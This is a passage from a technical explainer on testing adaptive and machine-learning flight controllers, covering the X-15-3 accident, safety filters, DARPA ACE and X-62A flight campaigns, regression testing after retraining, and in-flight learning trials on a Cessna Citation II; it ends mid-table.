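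Leakage continually pulls the gain back down. If the update law becomes k' = x² − 0.001k, the gain settles at 10 again, though doubling the push would take it to 15.9, just past the limit. Leakage also makes the system forget what it has learned. In calm air the gain decays by about 6% a minute, so a naturally unstable aircraft could lose the gain it needs during a long quiet stretch and have to relearn it from a growing error. Designers can make the gain decay towards a tested value instead of zero, but if damage makes that value wrong, the leakage will still pull the gain towards it. Emami and colleagues report that the F-15B programme added both dead zones and a weight decrement, a form of leakage, to its network.

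Projection keeps the gain inside a permitted range by blocking any update that would move it outside. With a range of 1 to 12, the gain reaches 12 after about 9.6 minutes and stays there, however strong the push is. The Lyapunov proof for the undisturbed aircraft still holds, provided the range includes a suitable k*. But engineers must know the safe range in advance for every flight condition. If the aircraft speeds up until its control surfaces are twice as effective, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 7.9, well inside the permitted range. A ceiling below 7.9 would be safe at both speeds, but it might be too low for an aircraft that had lost half a control surface.

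A rate limit only delays the drift. If the gain can rise by at most 0.01 per second, the loop goes unstable after about 31 minutes instead of 21.5. The extra time is useful if a monitor or a pilot can act in that time. The limit also slows recovery. After five minutes the error is still 0.25, compared with 0.10 without the limit.

Freezing a system stops its learning, so tests of the frozen system stay valid until someone restarts the learning. But a frozen controller cannot adapt to the next failure, and it keeps everything it has learned, including errors. If engineers had frozen the Citation's model while its parameters were inverted, the inverted commands would have continued.

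A reset restores a version that engineers have already tested. Resetting the gain to 1 every 15 minutes would keep the loop stable and make a 15-minute test representative of a much longer flight under the same disturbance. But each reset would raise the error from 0.07 back to 1, and an aircraft that depended on what it had learned since being damaged might not survive the reset.

### The loss of X-15-3

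The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from dense air, where its control surfaces were powerful, to near-vacuum, where they hardly worked. On the third airframe, X-15-3, a Honeywell system called the MH-96 adjusted its own gains to compensate. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Here, unlike in the drift example, the system measured the approach of instability. It also kept the aircraft close to instability on purpose, because high gain made the response fast and consistent.

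The system worked well for years. Over 65 flights, to a maximum altitude of 354,200 feet, NASA found that the aircraft's response stayed nearly constant in almost all aerodynamic flight conditions, and that designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data beforehand. But stray signals and the pilot's own commands sometimes lowered the gains at bad moments. At other times the gain exceeded its critical value and the aircraft's motion diverged. Pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed, partly because the gains adjusted to compensate. NASA treated this as a sign of reliability, though it also means that adaptation can hide a fault from the crew. On the system's first flight, in December 1961, a persistent yaw oscillation stopped when the pilot selected a fixed gain.

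On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only flight accident to kill a crew member aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the start of the trouble to the motor of a wingtip experiment, which began arcing one minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Management had not required environmental tests of the experiment because they did not consider it flight-critical. Warning lights came on and the telemetry became erratic, but ground control kept telling Adams that he was on track. His main attitude display had two modes, and his control inputs suggest that he mistook one for the other. The aircraft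 drifted in yaw and entered a spin at close to Mach 5.

The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth to their stops at full speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. According to NASA, the original accident board also held that the MH-96 caused the break-up, but it attributed the earlier deviation to distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo. The later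 review found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres. On both accounts, the adaptive system made the emergency unsurvivable after something else had started it.

Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at or near its maximum gain. Orr told NASA (2015) that they had considered the oscillation benign when they looked at the control system by itself. The maximum gain limited learning, much as projection does, but a single limit worked poorly across such a range of conditions. In thin air, the control surfaces had almost no effect, so the gains rose to the maximum. The surfaces became powerful again during the descent, so a gain that was harmless at 250,000 feet could be dangerous at 100,000 feet unless it fell quickly enough.

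Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, examine whether a controller designed with a Lyapunov proof would have done better than the MH-96. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. With a reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, dived, spun and went into a limit cycle. They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that combined a table of fixed gains with an adaptive correction. The new controller calculated how much of the tracking error came from control surfaces reaching their stops, and learned only from the rest. The simulated aircraft recovered and completed its manoeuvre. Their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes an earlier version of the analysis.

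Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with modern controllers, which goes well beyond their evidence. They assumed the 80% loss of control effectiveness, and their simulation reproduced neither the excessive wing-rocking nor the recovery from the spin. They also reconstructed the sequence of events from radio transcripts, whereas *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and describes electrical and instrument failures that substantially affected the pilot's decisions. A better update law would not have corrected a misread display. The simulation does make it plausible that an update law can cope with a sudden loss of control effectiveness without driving the control surfaces into a limit cycle.

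### Trying only settings that are probably safe

Projection needs a safe range worked out beforehand. In safe exploration, the learner extends that range itself by trying only settings it predicts to be safe with a stated confidence. As early as 2016, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used a safe exploration algorithm called SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor.

The algorithm starts from a setting that engineers know is safe. After each trial, a statistical model predicts the performance of nearby settings, with an uncertainty range for each. The algorithm may try a setting only if the low end of its range is above a safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is a stability margin of 0.2, and the model predicts a margin of 0.5 ± 0.4 for a gain of 7 (invented figures). The margin could be as low as 0.1, so the algorithm must not try that gain. If a trial at a gain of 6 then narrows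 the prediction to 0.5 ± 0.2, the low end rises to 0.3 and the algorithm may try a gain of 7.

This depends on performance changing smoothly from one setting to the next, and on measuring the right thing. In the drift example, tracking error falls steadily all the way to a gain of 15.7, so an algorithm that used it to measure safety would predict that 16 would be slightly better still. Measuring how quickly the aircraft settled after a jolt would show the danger approaching. It also matters whether the stated confidence applies to each trial or to the whole campaign. A confidence of 95% for each trial would allow about five unsafe trials in a hundred, which is much less strict than 95% for the whole campaign.

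### A safety filter that learns in the wind

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) applies similar caution to a safety filter's model of the aircraft. The filter learns in flight how the aircraft differs from the model, and keeps a wider margin while its estimate of that difference is poor.

Three processes run at different speeds. A neural network retrains about twice a second to estimate the disturbance that the basic model leaves out. Conformal prediction runs ten times a second. It compares the network's recent predictions with what the drone did and calculates an error margin D, giving more weight to the latest errors. It uses only data gathered after the network's last update, so the network isn't tested on its own training data. The filter runs 100 times a second and chooses a command that is safe for every disturbance within D of the estimate. The estimate combines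 the three most recent networks, which limits how much any one update can change it.

In the hardware tests, a 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles while three fans blew air at 7.6 metres per second. It had to stay at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle. Pan and colleagues flew each controller five times and set the confidence level at 90%.

| Controller | Time inside the 1-metre limit | Average distance from the limit |
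|---|---|---|
| Robust filter, no learning | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Learning after 500 samples | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Learning after 2,400 samples | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Trained beforehand, one stage | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Trained beforehand, two stages | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The second and third rows show the value of a warm start. Both controllers learned entirely in flight, but one began training its first network after about 4 seconds of data and the other waited for about 20. Waiting cut the time inside the limit by almost three-quarters, even though the drone flew slightly closer to the obstacles on average. Requiring a minimum amount of data before learning can affect the controls is therefore an easy limit to add, although an aircraft that has just been damaged may not have 20 seconds to wait.

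More training did not always make the drone safer. The second stage of advance training let it fly closer to the obstacles but more than tripled the time it spent inside the limit. The filter that did not learn had the best safety record and kept the greatest distance. With five flights per controller, the smaller differences may be due to chance. However, every learning controller crossed the limit at least once, although Pan and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing safety at all times.

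Part of the explanation is that the guarantee is only probabilistic. The hardware tests also used an approximate margin, which is valid only if the drone's measured motion gives a good estimate of the disturbance. Pan and colleagues prove a stricter margin without this approximation, but they tested it only in simulation, where it made the filter much more cautious. With one obstacle and a disturbance that changed over time, the filter with the proven margin, learning in flight, kept the simulated robot an average of 2.62 metres from the obstacle, compared with 1.59 metres for the robust filter, which learned nothing about the shape of the disturbance.

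## Flight testing a system retrained between flights

Engineers who retrain a system between flights can test each new version on the ground first, but only as thoroughly as the flying schedule allows.

Staged testing takes a system through increasingly realistic settings, usually from simulation to flight, with criteria for moving from one to the next. Within a stage, build-up means starting with low-risk test points and moving to riskier ones only after each step meets set criteria. *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) includes a simple example, in which a flight instructor flew a fixed test card of seven manoeuvres in a simulator. In each manoeuvre the pilot smoothly raised and lowered the load factor at a steady airspeed, and the load on the structure increased over the course of the card.

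Build-up testing works because each step gives evidence about the next. An aircraft that behaved as predicted at 2 g and 3 g will probably do so at 4 g. If engineers retrain the controller after the 3 g point, they also have to assume that the new version would have passed at 2 g and 3 g.

### From simulation to a crewed jet

Shield AI's dogfighting agent shows how these stages work. The company built it for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme in which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used close-range air combat to test whether pilots could trust AI. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, its agents trained in millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. Before live flight, Shield AI expected an agent to win more than 90% of the fights it began on the offensive and lose fewer than 10% of those it began on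 the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the agent flew, how well it managed g-loads and how accurately it aimed.

Simulation can expose bad tactics and rule violations over far more encounters than anyone could fly, but it misses any hazard the simulator leaves out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that ACE's agents consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe. Engineers added the structural limits before live flight. A win rate measured without those limits is weak evidence of how well an agent would fight in a real aircraft, which overloading can damage.

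Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal faults in timing and in the connections between components. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for a small satellite on which a neural network chose where to point a sensor. The tests included thousands of runs on a simple physics model, ten with the flight processor connected to a simulator, and eight that added the real attitude-control board. The processor runs showed that the network was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and that there was an error in how the pointing commands were calculated.

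In those runs, the simulated satellite responded to the network's commands. Engineers often test flight processors with prerecorded data instead, which shows whether the software runs and how fast. But a command sent too early has no effect on a recording, so that kind of test would not have revealed the settling problem.

Ground tests on the X-62A come next. The parked aircraft can act as its own simulator, as Chris Cotting of the Air Force Test Pilot School explained in Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using*. Before any AI flew the aircraft, the school also flew it to check that the F-16's own flight controls still worked with the new simulation and autonomy computers on board. Retraining an agent gives no reason to repeat those flights, because the new computers are independent of the flight controls.

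Live flight is the first test of the agent against the real aircraft's motion, and the first chance for pilots to judge it from the cockpit. The safety pilot, an F-16 instructor with special training on the X-62A, flies the jet to the planned height and speed from the back seat. The person in the front seat loads an agent from a tablet, and control passes to it at the press of a button. The safety pilot can return the jet to ordinary F-16 controls at any time. In late 2022, only three people were qualified as safety pilots for the X-62A.

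Shield AI lists "knock-it-off" criteria for stopping a test, which included descending below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The X-62A also has automatic safety trips that monitor more than 200 limits and can disconnect the agent. The Air Current reports that the Air Force proved this system in the late 1990s and left its core unchanged when it added machine learning.

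Teams can also rehearse each flight in simulation. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes a campaign with about 200 hours of autonomous taxiing, take-offs, cruise and landings, in which the team simulated every test before flying it. A rehearsal gives the crew a prediction to compare with the real flight, so they can stop the test if the two diverge. For a retrained system, the prediction is reliable only if the team rehearses with the version that will fly.

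A later stage can remove some of these protections. On 25 July 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) flew machine-learning agents for three hours on the uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* says the flight proved a multi-layer safety framework. Such a flight tests whether the automatic protections are enough without a pilot on board to notice trouble that their designers did not foresee. The aircraft with the least protection does not always fly last. The Valkyrie flight came before the X-62A's first dogfight with a crewed opponent, which put more people at risk.

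### The Air Combat Evolution flights

ACE's original plan included a phase with smaller aircraft before the full-size F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme skipped this phase because the X-62A was available, which saved a year or more. In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew their AI agents on the X-62A against simulated opponents. AFRL used the same aircraft for a separate programme on longer-range combat.

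Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights across both programmes between 1 and 16 December. Breaking Defense dates the first flights to 9 December and reports about eight sorties for ACE and six for AFRL by the 16th. Its total might be higher because sorties that carried agents from both programmes were counted twice.

On 9 December the X-62A flew with one AI system, then took off again less than two hours later with a completely different one. Engineers at the aircraft can swap in an agent that is already prepared within minutes, but changing an agent in response to flight data takes longer. A profile of Cotting from Edwards Air Force Base gives 14 hours as the shortest time taken to update an agent and fly it, and Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes a daily cycle in which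 engineers made changes overnight and flew them the next morning.

The X-62A then flew live dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

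If 1,200 mph was the closing speed, two jets flying straight at each other would go from 2,000 feet apart to the 1,000-foot limit in about 0.6 seconds. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act. A safety pilot who waited until the jets reached the limit would therefore have acted too late. The pilot had to judge from the geometry of the approach whether the agent would turn away, and the earlier, slower-developing engagements gave pilots some experience in making that judgement.

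Officially, the campaign involved 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). DefenseScoop, citing the Defense Department, reports that the 21 flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 came before the dogfights began. Both figures are well attested, but it is unclear whether the flight total includes the dogfights.

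The changes average nearly 5,000 lines per flight, but line counts are a poor measure of how much an agent changed. Retraining can alter every weight in a network without changing any code, and a long revision to data recording might not affect how the aircraft flies.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots had not needed to take over during earlier flights either. These are the programme's own claims, and neither account gives the number of times the automatic trips disconnected an agent. Officials declined to release the win-loss record, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the later versions fought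 better than the earlier ones.

### How flight differed from simulation

After the December 2022 flights, Hefron said that the team had met no major issues but had found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA's announcement does not describe them. Shield AI gives one example from early test flights, in which pilots found that its agent closed too aggressively when lining up a gun shot. They suggested tying closing speed to distance from the target. Engineers built this rule into training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately, but it gives no figures.

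In this example, the simulator may have misrepresented how the aircraft moved, so that an approach that was stable in simulation became unstable in the air. Engineers would then need to correct the simulator and question every result that depended on the error. Alternatively, the agent may have flown exactly as it did in simulation, and the pilots objected to what they saw. In that case, engineers would only need to change what the training rewards.

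A 2025 Test Pilot School project called Have Remy produced a similar surprise. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents to evade missiles and trained them in simplified simulations with randomised conditions. The idea was that an agent that could handle many inaccurate versions of the aircraft would probably handle the real one. The best agents progressed through medium- and high-fidelity simulations, and at least five went on to a half-dozen live flights against simulated missiles. The crew took over once an agent had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

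The agents mostly behaved as expected, and participants agreed that the agents had made the transition to flight. But to turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which made the crew float in their seats. Students had already watched the agents from a simulator cockpit, but a ground simulator can't make its occupants float. The manoeuvre may have been an effective way to dodge a missile but a poor choice for an aircraft with people on board.

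Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues published a direct comparison of their satellite's flight with simulations. The satellite's attitude was usually within 5 degrees of the simulated attitude, and the largest differences came as it settled after big turns. The team ran these simulations after the flight, using its actual starting conditions, because nobody could have known those conditions precisely in advance. The comparison therefore shows that the model represented the satellite well, but not that the team could have predicted the flight.

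Some differences can go into the simulator before anyone flies. van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, trained a small interceptor drone with a simulated camera that saw its target late, misjudged its outline and sometimes lost it for a while. They set the chance of detecting a target at distance d metres as

P = 0.05 + 0.95e^(−d/150)

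which is about 40% at 150 metres and 18% at 300. The trained network later intercepted manoeuvring aircraft in real flight. A dogfighting agent faces none of these problems while its opponent is simulated, because software can give it the opponent's exact position.

### Live sensors and an ordinary F-16

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tried an agent with a real sensor and a real target, in tests called HAVE HEAT. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects and tracks other aircraft by their heat. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, written by Kohler for the Air Force, reports that agents used the live infrared data to steer the jet towards an airborne target and intercept it. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, says the Air Force and the manufacturer announced the results on 4 August.

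The figure of 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2026), which also identifies the target as a T-38 jet. The company calls the intercepts successful but does not say how many the agent attempted or how close it came to the intended position. Succeeding in all 27 of 27 attempts would be impressive, but if the agent attempted 60, the sensor may have been causing trouble about half the time.

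The school ran a second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, in parallel. It put another company's agent on the X-62A, tested improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user, and added new chips for processing sensor data. The teams finished the ground tests for both programmes within three months. Kohler does not report how often the safety rules intervened or whether any agent broke a limit.

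Combining these changes in one campaign tests whether they work together, which was part of the purpose, but it makes an unexpected result harder to explain because the agent, the rules and the hardware may all be new. A change to the safety rules can also affect more of the earlier evidence than a new agent does, because every agent flown under the old rules relied on them.

On 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base. The aircraft belongs to VENOM, a programme that converts ordinary F-16s into test aircraft. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. James Valpiani, the DARPA programme manager, said the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged. If so, engineers can still rely on earlier tests of that software, but they need to test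 the new connections.

DARPA's announcement says that pilots monitor the agent, but it mentions no automatic system like the X-62A's safety trips. The kit may include one, but if it does not, the safety pilot has to catch faults that the X-62A would have caught automatically. In *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, Kohler describes the X-62A as a sandbox for development and VENOM as a way to test autonomy in operational settings. DARPA plans to test several agents on the VENOM aircraft and eventually to fly several aircraft together, which would add interactions that no test of a single aircraft can reveal.

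### Which tests to repeat after retraining

An AFRL official credited the programme's speed to the X-62A's safety trips, which let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours without running into airworthiness or safety problems. Earlier tests of the trips remain valid after an update, but they provide no evidence that the new version will fight, navigate or handle a sensor fault as well as the old one.

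For ordinary code, engineers can use change-impact analysis to decide which tests to repeat after a change. They trace which other functions use the changed one and which requirements those functions serve, then repeat the tests for those requirements. Suppose a programmer caps closing speed at 200 feet per second when the target is within 2,000 feet. Engineers can see from the code that the cap doesn't affect commands at 4,000 feet, so earlier tests of those commands are still valid.

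Retraining has no such boundary. Even a learned rule with only two parameters shows why:

closing speed = w × range + b

Range is in thousands of feet and speed in feet per second. With w = 100 and b = 200 (invented values), the rule commands 300 at 1,000 feet and 600 at 4,000 feet. Pilots find 300 too fast, so engineers retrain the rule on examples at 1,000 feet until it commands 200. Standard training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error, which here reduces w to 50 and b to 150. This corrects the command at 1,000 feet but also unintentionally lowers the command at 4,000 feet from 600 to 350.

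Shield AI corrected its agent's closing speed through training, so this kind of side effect was possible there too. Engineers can reduce it by including long-range examples in the retraining data, but that protects only the situations they think to include. A large network can distinguish between situations much better than a two-parameter rule, so the side effects may be smaller. But they are harder to find, because engineers cannot tell from thousands of altered weights which manoeuvres will change.

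Engineers can compare behaviour instead of code. They give the old and new versions the same recorded flight data, then repeat the tests in which the two versions' commands differ. This is probably the most useful form of impact analysis for a network, but it can miss important changes. The recordings come from flights by the old version, and the new version may take the aircraft into situations that the recordings do not contain. Small differences can also accumulate. If the new version rolls the aircraft 0.5 degrees per second faster and nothing corrects it, the aircraft will be banked 10 degrees further after 20 seconds.

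A proof that covered every new version would remove much of the need for repeat tests. DefenseScoop quotes a Defense Department statement that the ACE team developed its methods for testing agents against safety rules "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". Without such a proof, a team has three main options:

| What the team repeats | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
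| Every test | Nobody has to guess what changed | Flight tests may take longer than the time between updates |
| Tests chosen by impact analysis | Effort goes to the behaviour most likely to have changed | The analysis may miss side effects of retraining |
| A fixed safety set | The cost is known, and engineers can compare versions directly | Faults outside the set go unnoticed |

The time needed to repeat every test depends on the stage. Suppose a full test set has 5,000 simulated fights, 40 hardware runs of 15 minutes each and 24 flight test points, with four points per sortie (all invented figures). A system that simulates a million fights a day would repeat the simulated fights in about seven minutes. The hardware runs would take ten hours, just short enough to fit into a night. The flight points would need six sorties, or three days at the X-62A's rate of two flights a day. A team that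 retrained every night could therefore repeat all the simulations but would never finish the flight points on a single version.

This favours combining fixed tests with tests chosen for each update. After every update, the team can repeat all the simulations, then run a fixed set of safety tests on the hardware and at the start of the first flight. It can choose the remaining flight test points by comparing how the old and new versions behave. For spacecraft, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues similarly recommend iterating rapidly in simple simulations and reserving hardware tests for high-risk scenarios or final designs. They add that concrete verification steps for systems that receive periodic updates are "not yet established".

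If developers see the results from a fixed set of tests and keep retraining until the agent passes, it may do well on those tests without improving elsewhere. An independent test team can keep some cases secret and add new ones at random. Even then, a small set can easily miss a fault. If an update makes the agent worse in 5% of situations, 20 randomly chosen tests would miss all of them about 36% of the time, so testers have to rely mainly on the large simulated set to find faults.

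The simulator can change as well. Edwards Air Force Base reports that data from X-62A flights improves both the agents and the models of the aircraft. When engineers correct the aircraft model, they should repeat the simulated tests even for an agent they have not retrained, because its earlier scores came from a less accurate model. Otherwise, when a later score is higher, they cannot tell whether the agent improved or the simulator became easier.

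The team also has to decide where to resume the build-up. If a new version has passed only in simulation, its first live engagement should not be nose to nose at 2,000 feet just because an earlier version reached that point. Starting again with a defensive engagement takes one test point and lets the safety pilot see how the new version flies while there is still time to take over. Repeating the whole sequence after every update would take up most of the flight time. A team that wants flight evidence about one version has to stop retraining long enough to collect it, which would take three days in the example above.

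## Flight testing a system that learns in the air

A controller that learns in flight changes during each manoeuvre, so the outcome of a test point depends on what the aircraft did before it. When engineers instead retrain a controller between flights, they know which version they are testing.

The one-state controller used earlier to explain stability proofs shows the effect. Its gain starts at 0 and rises while any tracking error remains. Suppose a tester jolts the aircraft twice, once to an error of 1 and once to an error of 2, and waits each time for the error to die away.

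| Order of the jolts | Peak error, small jolt | Peak error, large jolt | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small jolt first | 1.41 | 2.00 | 3.45 |
| Large jolt first | 1.00 | 2.24 | 3.45 |

Both orders end with the same controller, but a tester would report that the error grew by 12% before it shrank if the large jolt came first, and no growth if it came second. Repeating a jolt doesn't resolve the difference, because the first jolt has already changed the controller.

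Steady flight rarely varies enough for the system to learn from, so engineers have to move the elevator on purpose. The system learns more from larger movements, but they take the aircraft further from the condition the team meant to test.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology ran into all of these problems when they flew a learning controller on a Cessna Citation II.

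### How the Citation controller learns

The controller repeatedly estimates a local model of the aircraft, estimates the future penalty from the current situation, and chooses the control movement that lowers this penalty.

For pitch control, the state x contains the pitch rate and the angle of attack, and δ is the elevator's deflection. Every millisecond the algorithm fits the relation

Δx_next = F Δx + G Δδ

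F describes how the latest change in motion carries over to the next instant, and G describes what a change in elevator adds to it. Constant sensor errors and imperfect trim have little effect on the relation because it contains only changes.

The fitting method is recursive least squares, which adjusts F and G after each measurement. A forgetting factor makes older measurements count for less. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, give a nominal factor of 0.99593 for pitch. At 1,000 updates a second, a measurement would keep about 36% of its weight after a quarter of a second and less than 2% after one second. The model can therefore follow a sudden change in the aircraft, but its estimate of the elevator's effect becomes unreliable soon after the elevator stops moving. The team added a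 small sine wave to the commands so the algorithm always had fresh information.

The second calculation starts from the cost at each instant:

c = Q e² + R δ²

Here e is the error in pitch rate, and the designers choose Q and R to trade accuracy against control effort. For pitch, they set Q to 50 and R to 1. The cost-to-go, V, adds up all future costs but discounts the later ones:

V(now) = c + γ V(next)

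The team set γ to 0.4, so a cost five steps ahead counts about 1% as much as a present one. This makes the estimate less sensitive to model errors, because predictions more than a few steps ahead barely matter.

The algorithm assumes that V is quadratic. With one state, V = Px², and the algorithm has to find P, which sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the cost is x² and each step shrinks x by 10%. Starting from a guess of P = 1, the equation gives 1 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 1.32, then 1.43, eventually settling at 1.48. On the Citation, the controller fitted P to a window of recent data. This took too much computation to run every millisecond, so it ran 20 times a second.

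Finally, the controller finds the change in elevator that minimises the expected cost and adds it to the measured deflection. This works only if the cost curve is bowl-shaped. If P becomes negative enough, the curve turns into a dome, and the same formula gives the command with the highest expected cost.

Konatala and colleagues call the method model-free because F, G and P start each trial with no information about the aircraft. However, they used knowledge of the aircraft to choose the controller's settings. They tuned the forgetting factor, γ, Q and R on a detailed simulation of this Citation, and when simulated tracking got worse at lower speeds, they made Q vary with dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air.

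### Clearing the controller for flight

Konatala and colleagues first ran the controller against a simulated aircraft, then substituted the generated C code and checked that the responses matched. They planned to connect the flight code to a real-time aircraft model next, but report that they could not do this before the flights because the model was not available as a module for the flight software.

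Instead, they moved on to ground tests with the parked aircraft, which confirmed that sensor data arrived and that the control surfaces followed dummy commands. But a parked aircraft does not pitch when its elevator moves, so the first time the flight computer controlled an aircraft that responded to its commands seems to have been in the air.

The team reduced this risk by testing the learning process in parts. In preliminary flight trials, they ran only the model estimation and checked the resulting parameters against the simulation after landing. They added the calculation of P in another trial and checked that too. They let the controller track commands only after these checks.

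On a standard Citation, cables connect the pilots' yoke and pedals to the control surfaces. The research aircraft also has an experimental fly-by-wire system, which turns a computer's commands into servo movements. Its developers had already tested it extensively and certified it under the European rules for large aeroplanes, so the learning software was the main untested component.

An engineer could use one laptop to engage, disengage or reset the controller and to change its settings. A second showed live data, including a "watchdog" that compared the model's predictions with the measured motion. The team could intervene if the two diverged.

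The team also limited the controller to either pitch or roll in each trial, while the surfaces for the other axis stayed at their trim positions. Software, rather than a pilot, gave the controller its rate commands. Each trial had to be long enough for the parameters to settle and short enough to fit within the available airspace.

### What happened in 36 trials

After the 21 trials of November 2022 and August 2023, the team ran 15 more in December 2023. The team tried two ways of organising the learning. In sequential learning, the system estimates its model for about 20 seconds while preset inputs move the control surfaces, and then freezes it. It then trains and freezes P before tracking the test commands. In continuous learning, everything keeps updating after the first 20 to 25 seconds.

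| Campaign | Type of learning | Trials | Marked as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Sequential | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023 | Sequential | 2 | 1 |
| August 2023 | Continuous | 11 | 11 |
| December 2023 | Continuous, including two initial checks | 15 | 13 |

In two of the sequential failures, both pitch trials, the estimated elevator effect had the wrong sign at the end of the first phase. The system froze this faulty model and trained on it. P then no longer produced a bowl-shaped cost curve, and the controller initially pitched the aircraft in the wrong direction.

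Konatala and colleagues suspect sensor noise and delay. Noise is a plausible cause because an elevator that swings 1 degree each way every two seconds moves at most 0.003 degrees in a millisecond, so a tiny measurement error can make it appear to move the other way. The position sensor also took only 100 readings a second, while the model updated 1,000 times a second. Filtering reduces the noise but adds more delay.

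The team proposes updating the model less often, or penalising estimates whose sign is physically impossible. But the team also lists tolerance of reversed sensor signals among the controller's advantages, and penalising unexpected signs would probably reduce that tolerance.

The uneven aileron sequence mentioned earlier contributed more to the failure of the November 2022 roll trials. This sequence, called a 3211, moves a control surface in alternate directions for three, two, one and one units of time. If each unit rolls the aircraft by 5 degrees, the bank angle goes to 15 degrees, back to 5, up to 10 and back to 5, so the aircraft ends up banked. The Citation is stable in pitch and tends to recover, but in roll it slowly departs from level flight unless something corrects it, and the controller could not yet do that.

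For the next campaign, the team shortened the learning phases and replaced the sequence with doublets, which are equal movements in each direction. The aircraft stayed level during the first phase. In the next sequential roll trial, however, the system froze its parameters before they had settled, and the aircraft again rolled away from level. The team never flew a successful roll trial with sequential learning.

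In that trial, the model had predicted the aircraft's motion well. In a pitch trial the previous November, the controller had tracked its commands decently despite large prediction errors. The watchdog was therefore useful for spotting a deteriorating model, but a good reading did not mean the controller would work.

Continuous learning has the better record, probably because later data can correct an early mistake. Its estimates of control effectiveness also varied widely, yet the aircraft remained under control. But some of the improvement may have other causes, since the team had also changed the teaching manoeuvres and gained experience by the time it switched to continuous learning. The standard for success was also loose. The specifications set no numerical limit on tracking error, and several successful trials had oscillating responses.

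### The 15 specifications

Konatala and colleagues list 15 specifications for the controller and report checks on 11 of them.

| Specification | Main check |
|---|---|
| Follow commanded pitch and roll rates | Flight |
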